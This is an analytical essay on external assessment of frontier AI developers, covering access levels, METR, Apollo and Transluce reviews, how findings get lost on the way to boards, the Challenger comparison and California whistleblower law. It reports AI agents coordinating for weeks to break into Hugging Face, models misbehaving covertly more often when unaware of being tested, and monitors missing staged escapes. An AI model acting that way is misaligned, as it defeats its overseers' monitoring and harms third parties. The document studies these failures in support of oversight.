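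An exception for shortages of qualified evaluators can also remove developers' incentive to end the shortage. Signatories of the EU code need outside evaluators only if they can find qualified ones, so a developer benefits when few are available. A developer that relies on this exception should have to name the organisations it approached and explain why each was unsuitable.

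## External assessors at work: access, scope and the right to publish

An assessor with no financial ties to a developer can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows it too little, or be unable to publish a correct one. The assessor's access and right to publish depend largely on terms the two sides settle before the work begins.

Suppose a developer brings in an outside organisation to assess the monitor in the earlier example. The assessment would go through eight steps.

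1. *Contract and scope.* The two sides agree on the question, the systems, the dates and the rules on publication. If the contract covers only the monitor on the company's coding tools, the assessor learns nothing about the monitor on training runs.
2. *Access.* The developer provides accounts and documents, and sometimes desks and laptops.
3. *Testing and interviews.* The assessor stages escapes, reads old alerts and asks the people who answered them what they did and why.
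4. *Draft.* The assessor writes down its conclusions, the evidence for each and what it could not examine.
5. *Company review.* The developer checks the draft for mistakes.
6. *Redaction.* The developer asks the assessor to remove confidential material.
7. *Private report.* The company, and ideally its board committee, receives the full version.
8. *Public report.* Everyone else receives whatever is left after redaction.

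METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was limited in both access and publication. METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw chains of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tool, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers know that OpenAI could have blocked it, but they cannot tell whether the approval process changed the text.

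### How narrow access misleads

Limited access can make an assessor miss a danger or report one that does not exist. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, link both errors to how deeply the assessor can look into the model, what information the developer provides and how much time the assessor has.

An assessor with *black-box* access sends the model prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and lets the assessor train the model further on its own data. An assessor with *white-box* access can see and change the internal states directly.

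An assessor who can test only the public product may get a refusal from the product's safeguards and conclude that the model cannot do the task. Usage limits may also prevent the assessor from making enough attempts to see a rare success. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, an assessor limited to 20 attempts has a 67% chance of seeing no success. With 200 attempts, that chance drops below 2%.

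A shortage of time can also cause false alarms. Suppose the model cannot do the task, but a faulty scoring program records 5% of its failures as successes. The chance of at least one false success in 20 attempts is 64%. The assessor would normally read the transcript, find the fault and run the test again, but may have to report first.

Grey-box access helps assessors study dangerous answers that a model rarely gives. They can use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word to estimate the chance of such an answer without waiting for one to appear.

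Information from the developer can prevent other mistakes. For example, an assessor who has read a model's standing instructions would know if the model failed a test only because those instructions told it to decline such requests. The developer can also share the results of its own tests. The least it can offer is an *attestation*, a formal statement that something is true. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Full reports and transcripts would let an assessor check such a statement.

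The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In one to three weeks, an assessor usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the assessor tested.

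Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, which they believe match the standards for "appropriate" access in the European code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
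| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as how accurate the safety filters are | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | More innovative processes | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

More of one kind of access does not necessarily make up for less of another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find through prompts alone, even for an assessor who has the whole training dataset. Similarly, a large set of internal documents is of little use to an assessor who has only a few days to review it.

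#### Models that recognise a test

More time does not help if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports experiments that measured this effect in OpenAI's o3. Removing reasoning in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the model's chain of thought, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

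Reading a model's chain of thought reveals that it suspects a test only if it mentions the suspicion there. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness of a test at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. An outside assessor who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of this awareness.

Apollo wants external evaluators to get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. It also tells evaluators to assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness always affects the results. The o3 experiments do not establish anything that general, but the assumption is a sensible precaution when an assessor cannot check it. Apollo is itself an external evaluator, so it stands to benefit from the access it requests.

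#### Why developers hesitate

Developers worry about leaks. Someone with grey-box access may work out details of a model's architecture, and the methods an assessor uses to get past a safeguard would also help an attacker. An assessor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. METR, which serves most of the leading American developers, had two security incidents in 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

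Charnock and colleagues think that companies can mostly manage the risks of deeper access as other industries do, with measures such as accounts that expire and logs of every file opened. A developer can also keep the model on its own servers and let the assessor examine it through a controlled interface. They add that companies already volunteer for external assessments, so the benefits might outweigh the costs. But companies have mostly volunteered for narrow access, which is little evidence of how they weigh the costs of deeper access.

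### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

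The assessment covered the company, whereas most earlier evaluations covered a single model before its release. This matters for internal agents, which can cause harm without being released.

METR asked whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (the harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

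The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July fit that forecast fairly well, because they had coordinated for weeks but OpenAI's staff stopped them within about a day of the alarm on 19 July.

#### What the companies could and could not control

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, though each could approve or withhold its own non-public information. They received a near-final draft to comment on a week before publication, and METR made small accuracy edits and additions in response. This gave METR much more freedom than it had a month later, when OpenAI required approval for the GPT-5.6 Sol post.

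METR acknowledges that any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also have facts removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the change highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

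METR says its need for good working relationships influenced these choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An editor might well cut such a claim anyway. Avoiding comparisons seems to me a larger loss, because a board that learns its company's monitoring is the weakest of four has a strong reason to act.

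METR needs access from developers, but it does not depend on them for money. It takes no payment for its risk assessments and raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so money does not explain this caution.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has often worked differently with Anthropic, examining the company's argument, set out in a report, that the risk from its models is low. This takes an assessor less work than building a case from nothing, but the assessor starts from the risks and evidence that the company has chosen.

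In the first review, in 2025, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own answers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for possible future obligations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. They assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might take harmful actions on their own, and judged the risk that this would contribute to a later catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's independent one. METR agreed with the conclusion, and its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make chains of thought harder to monitor.

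#### Agreement with the conclusion, doubts about the argument

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the alignment tests. METR thought the model might have recognised some of them as tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, and suspected there was more.

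The review in May was harsher. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development, and had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research by METR had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument did not account for the chance that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

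METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In the March review, METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

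This seriously limits what the two reviews can do for a board. Weeks of uneventful public use are good evidence that a model is safe to keep on the market, but nobody has that evidence when deciding whether to release it. If METR had reviewed the May argument before release, it might have had to tell Anthropic that the case was inadequate.

METR's handling of revisions deserves copying. Anthropic changed both reports after receiving comments, and METR reviewed the original and revised versions of each. It told readers to rely on its review of the original. Otherwise, a company could use the reviewer's comments to repair a weak report and publish it with a favourable review, without readers knowing how weak the first version was.

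METR has continued this work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. On 20 October it published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and on 5 November it published a review of the section on automated research.

### Assessors on site

Assessors who work inside a company can follow up a question the same afternoon, but they may have very little time. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, initially had two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for a total of six days, the magazine Mother Jones reported.

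Over those six days, the three investigators had 18 working days between them. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all, each investigator would have had to get through about 3,900 a day, or one every seven or eight seconds for eight hours, with no time left for transcripts of what the agents did.

They therefore had AI agents do much of the reading, and acknowledged that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

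The weakness affects some of their findings more than others. Ordinary software can count messages, so the figures for the size of the message board are probably sound. The conclusion that agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked depends on interpretation, so it is more likely to be affected by the analysis agents' mistakes. Investigators could measure the problem by checking a random sample by hand. If they read 300 messages and found that the AI had misread 5% of them, the true rate would probably lie between about 2.5% and 7.5%. At a minute per message, the check would take five hours.

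In a longer exercise that overlapped with that investigation, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to stress-test its system for monitoring internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they had to be escorted and to work on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

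OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations, when they had less access. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

METR had already done a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security systems. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise. METR used the findings in its Frontier Risk Report.

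### The September pledges and OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Employee-level access for external assessors has no settled meaning, since an employee on one team may see nothing of another team's work. METR offered a reasonable test in an October proposal for assessing unreleased models. It suggested that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

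On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. This is broader than OpenAI's earlier practice. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) described third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about the capabilities and safeguards of OpenAI's models. The company now also wants assessors to find failures it did not anticipate.

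OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. The first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The accord also lists biological and chemical threats, so OpenAI would need other assessors or a later phase to cover them.

#### What each assessor will do

Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward this behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Because OpenAI agreed to these claims in advance, Apollo knows what evidence to ask for. But Apollo will examine only the models and periods in the agreement, so the third claim could be true for the agreed period even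 if a model had attempted subversion the month before.

METR's first assessment is more open-ended. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by earning rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run, test checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different stages of training) and read records of what the models did. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second test of OpenAI's monitoring.

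Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly). The work was due to start in early December and run through the year-end holidays. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot as a first step towards a fuller assessment in early 2027, and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

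Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's role is closer to advising the first line than to checking it.

Apollo and Transluce both look for deception, but on different terms. Transluce published its terms, while Apollo's are described in its own statements and in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

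| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Four agreed claims about subversion | OpenAI's alignment tests after training |
| Main evidence | Code, datasets, training results, checkpoints | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Refusal of access | OpenAI may cite technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property | OpenAI decides on extra requests; Transluce will publish what it asked for and the answers |
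| Contact with staff | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Attestation | Required before Apollo publishes something it learned only from employees | No such rule in the published terms |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unreleased models | Access to selected ones | Access, but no published results on internal-only models |
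| Disputes | Apollo may state that OpenAI declined an attestation, and explain the effect of redactions | Transluce may go to executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee |

Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and workspace. The embedded staff need OpenAI's approval, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is a reasonable precaution for a company with secrets, though it could also keep out critics.

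The published Transluce terms contain no cooling-off period, so they would not stop an embedded assessor from taking a job at OpenAI soon afterwards. An assessment organisation can have the same conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, and rules about individual employees do not address this conflict.

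### Whether OpenAI has a veto

Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the article disclosed. But the terms support the objection, because OpenAI decides which models, documents and employees the assessors see.

The terms mostly contradict the stronger charge that OpenAI can veto the findings. Transluce has editorial control over its report. Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because the data might look bad. In June, however, OpenAI did have a veto over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

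The word "simply" weakens Apollo's protection, because many unfavourable findings about safeguards are also sensitive. In the earlier example of a monitor that misses a third of staged escapes, OpenAI could cite security to withhold the failure rate. Apollo and Transluce can both explain how a redaction affects their conclusions, which would at least alert readers to the gap. Transluce can also take the dispute to the Safety and Security Committee.

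OpenAI can come close to blocking a finding altogether when it concerns an internal-only model, because Transluce cannot publish results about those models. If Transluce found that such a model behaved like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the public would not learn of it from Transluce. The committee would still receive the full, unredacted findings, and its members would have to decide whether anyone else should know.

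The other situation is when Apollo learns something in conversation. If an engineer says that alerts often go unread at weekends, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently, for instance from the alert logs. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistaken remark, but it also lets the company block publication of facts that exist only in people's memories, such as why on-call staff advised against stopping the run on 27 June. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

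### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. After the Hugging Face attack, those messages might have shown whether the people who saw the agents' notes in May told anyone else.

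Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators, and the company has since dismissed him. He accused it of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise" and argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job. Mowshowitz also concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but not the pledge. He still welcomes the programme, because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody forced it to choose any.

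OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can use a set process to obtain statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

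The reply is partly convincing about scope. An assessor with six weeks can do more with one well-chosen set of tests than with access to the whole company, and METR's freedom to set its own priorities within a large training run is valuable. The reply is less convincing about contact with staff. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report something that managers would rather keep quiet is the least likely to accept that condition. OpenAI could fix this without giving assessors access to its Slack, by letting any employee speak to an assessor in confidence while keeping the rules on what the assessor may publish.

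### The other developers

Google and Meta have already undergone outside assessment, as both gave METR internal models and non-public information for the Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Featured Research* lists Amazon among the companies with which METR has piloted risk assessments, and xAI among those that have given it access to models. METR tentatively planned to repeat the Frontier Risk Report process in late 2026. A second round would show whether the four companies accept stricter terms, such as giving up the right to withdraw without public notice.

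Since its September pledge, Anthropic has had METR evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before release and review the two sections of its August risk report. These engagements follow the older pattern, in which an outsider tests a finished model or reads the company's own case. METR mentions no embedded staff in its record of them, so they do not by themselves fulfil the pledge. A METR employee's three weeks of testing Anthropic's monitoring came closer, but that was six months before the pledge.

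## From a written finding to the person who decides

An assessor's findings must reach someone who can act on them, however good its access. Suppose the external assessor of the monitor in the earlier example stages 60 escapes, all along known routes, and the monitor misses 20. The assessor records this correctly. In three weeks the board committee will decide whether the company may start a larger training run. To reach the committee, the report has to pass through the head of monitoring, the head of safety and the chief executive. Unlike a live alarm, it has no time limit, so it can wait in any of their inboxes.

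### How a correct finding gets lost

The company's rules may send the board only findings rated "high". Nobody came to harm in the test, so the head of monitoring rates the gap "medium", below the reporting threshold. The company also rates each finding separately, so nine medium findings on the same monitor would not reach the board, though directors would want to know about them.

If the finding does qualify, somebody has to shorten it. "The monitor missed 20 of 60 staged escapes" becomes "the assessor identified opportunities to improve coverage". The new wording is true, so nobody in the chain feels they have misled anyone. Caveats disappear even more easily, and the result usually looks better without them. If "caught 40 of 60 escapes along known routes" becomes "catches two-thirds of escapes", a director will assume the rate also applies to agents that look for new routes, which the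 assessor never tested.

The report may also come too late. If managers get four weeks to comment on the draft, the report reaches the committee a week after the decision, and the directors have to weigh the finding against the cost of stopping a run that has already started.

Sometimes the report goes only to the manager it criticises, who is often the assessor's main contact because he or she arranged the access. A conscientious manager might fix a faulty monitor at once without telling anyone, and the board would then never learn that it had relied on that monitor for months.

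Even a finding that reaches the directors can come to nothing if nobody is responsible for acting on it. For example, the directors may ask for better monitoring coverage. The security staff run the monitor but cannot change the network, and the researchers who control the network think the monitor is somebody else's job, so at the next meeting each group is still waiting for the other.

A warning at OpenAI may have reached executives and gone no further. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats described in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from The New York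 Times and added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the group. The California Attorney General likewise alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the state seemed to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

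If the account of the two employees is right, their warning had already reached executives with the power to act on it. It could have gone further only through a route to the directors that bypassed those executives.

### The cost of each hand-off

Suppose the assessor finds a fault with probability 0.95, and the finding is passed on at each hand-off with probability 0.9. The report goes through four hand-offs, from the assessor to the head of monitoring, then to the head of safety, the chief executive and the committee. The committee hears of the fault with probability 0.95 × 0.9⁴, or about 62%.

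Even an assessor that never missed a fault would raise the figure only to 66%. If the assessor sends its report straight to the committee, only one hand-off remains and the figure rises to 86%. If it uses both routes, and losses on one are unrelated to losses on the other, the figure is 92%.

The last column of the table shows what the committee can conclude from hearing nothing. It assumes that the directors initially thought a fault was as likely as not, and that the assessor never reports a fault that doesn't exist.

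| Route | Chance that the committee hears of an existing fault | Chance that a fault exists if the committee hears nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Four hand-offs | 62% | 27% |
| Four hand-offs, perfect assessor | 66% | 26% |
| Direct line only | 86% | 13% |
| Both routes | 92% | 8% |

The 0.9 figure is illustrative and probably too high for the findings that matter most. People have more reason to soften a finding that would delay a release than one that would take an afternoon to fix, and everyone in the chain may share that reason. If an unwelcome finding survives each hand-off with probability 0.7, the committee hears of it only 24% of the time.

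The calculation also leaves out the benefits of hand-offs. The head of monitoring might notice that the assessor had tested an old version of the software, and a committee that received every draft directly would waste time on mistakes. That is a reason to let managers check the facts and attach a reply, which they can do without the power to hold the report back.

### The Challenger launch decision

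The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas leaked through. William Rogers's commission reconstructed the night before the launch in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them. When the forecast for Florida turned unusually cold, Thiokol's engineers feared that the O-rings would stiffen and seal too slowly. They presented their evidence to Marshall's managers in a conference call on the evening of 27 January. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any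 earlier flight.

Marshall's managers objected strongly. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another manager said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then said that management had to make the decision and told Lund to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Mason polled only the four managers, including Lund and himself, and all of them supported the launch. Thiokol returned to the call, described the evidence as inconclusive and recommended launching. Marshall asked for the recommendation in writing. Thiokol faxed a page that presented the reasons for launching as an engineering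 assessment and did not mention that the engineers still disagreed.

Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, who had the final say on the launch at NASA headquarters, should also have heard about the dispute. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich late that night about ice on the launch pad and rough seas in the booster recovery area. They did not mention the O-rings, because they considered the question settled at their own level. Aldrich and Moore therefore approved the launch without knowing that Thiokol had first advised against it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

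Here too, the objection had to pass through four hand-offs, from the engineers to Thiokol's managers, then to Marshall, to Aldrich and to Moore. It reached Marshall, but Thiokol's managers then withdrew it under pressure, and Marshall's managers did not tell Aldrich about it.

An older finding had gone no further. In 1985 Marshall had placed a formal launch constraint on the joint because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

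A direct line to Moore might not have been enough. NASA headquarters had received a briefing on O-ring damage in August 1985, and the commission judged it detailed enough to require repairs before the next flight. The engineers had also concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. Because damage had occurred at 75°F as well as at 53°F, there seemed to be no clear link with cold. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four of the colder ones. If the engineers had gone straight to Moore, they would have shown him the same incomplete evidence.

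### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. An external assessor's customer is also the company whose controls it criticises. The burden of proof also moved, much as it did at OpenAI on 27 June. Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show it was safe.

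The comparison is weaker on timing. Named people must approve or reject a launch at a fixed moment, whereas a developer's internal agents may run for months without anyone having to approve them again. The company can still stop the agents after a late finding, which was not possible with Challenger after launch, but no approaching deadline forces anyone to ask about open findings.

Thiokol's engineers could also cite a number from real flights, 53°F. Researchers who worry about a model seldom have such a measured limit, so managers can more easily dismiss their warnings as opinion. Some of those warnings will be wrong, and a board that halted work for every one would soon start to ignore them.

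Mulloy and Reinartz kept the dispute from more senior managers. By the House Democrats' account, the executives already knew of the warnings, so the concern would be whether they told the directors. The public may never learn how far up the warnings went. The Rogers Commission published testimony from the people on the call, whereas California complains that OpenAI is withholding details of its incidents.

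### The staff route past management

An employee who believes a manager has suppressed a finding can take it to a more senior manager, internal audit if the company has one, the outside assessor or the government. Internal audit is a natural choice because it answers to the board, but few developers' safety frameworks mention it.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, regulates some of these routes. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes more requirements on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its reporting rules are in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces.

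A large developer must provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. Employees may use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the part of SB 53 that covers safety frameworks and incident reports. The company must update an employee who reports every month on its investigation and response. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

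This closes several of the gaps described above. The directors are entitled to the reports as well as the company's responses, and employees can see from the monthly update when a report has stalled. But SB 53 doesn't specify who runs the process, and the exclusion covers only officers and directors, so a less senior manager could handle a complaint about his or her own team. Directors may also wait up to a quarter to hear of a report. If an employee had reported OpenAI's agents on 27 June, the company could have waited until late September to tell the directors, about eleven weeks after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

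#### The threshold

That employee might not have qualified in the first place. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that nobody can calculate the harm from a novel AI risk that precisely, and that the threshold will discourage reports. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

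The other ground is easier to use. A developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own published framework, misleads the public about it or fails to report a serious incident, so an employee can report the breach without estimating deaths. The institute reads California law as protecting any employee who reports such a breach to the government. On its reading, when a catastrophic risk breaks no law, only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents are protected for reporting it.

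#### Protection from retaliation

An employee who sues must show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees, and it must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to grant a temporary order. State fines are small by comparison, at up to $10,000 per violation.

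The institute also points out that good faith is enough to use the internal channel, but an employee needs "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest worry on thin evidence may therefore have used the channel correctly but have no claim under the section if their name gets out and they face retaliation.

SB 53 generally does not protect contractors, although developers often use them to test safety, and it does not protect outside evaluators. It protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over them, or colleagues covered by the same rules who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits external assessors such as METR, which form the accord's third layer, so the law does not protect an employee who tells them what managers left out.

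From January 2027, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the attorney general to produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of the staff reports the office has reviewed. These totals could show whether anyone uses the outside route. They will not include concerns that companies received through their own channels, so a low total might mean either that those channels work or that employees are afraid to report.

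### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all safety researchers who had publicly criticised the pace or direction of AI development. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

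The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected that the three researchers had passed secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three researchers.

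#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's research leaders said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three researchers had published the day before, but did not describe the breach, saying that they generally keep employment matters private. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), they denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising them. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

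#### The researchers' account

Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for preserving readable chains of thought, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets first.

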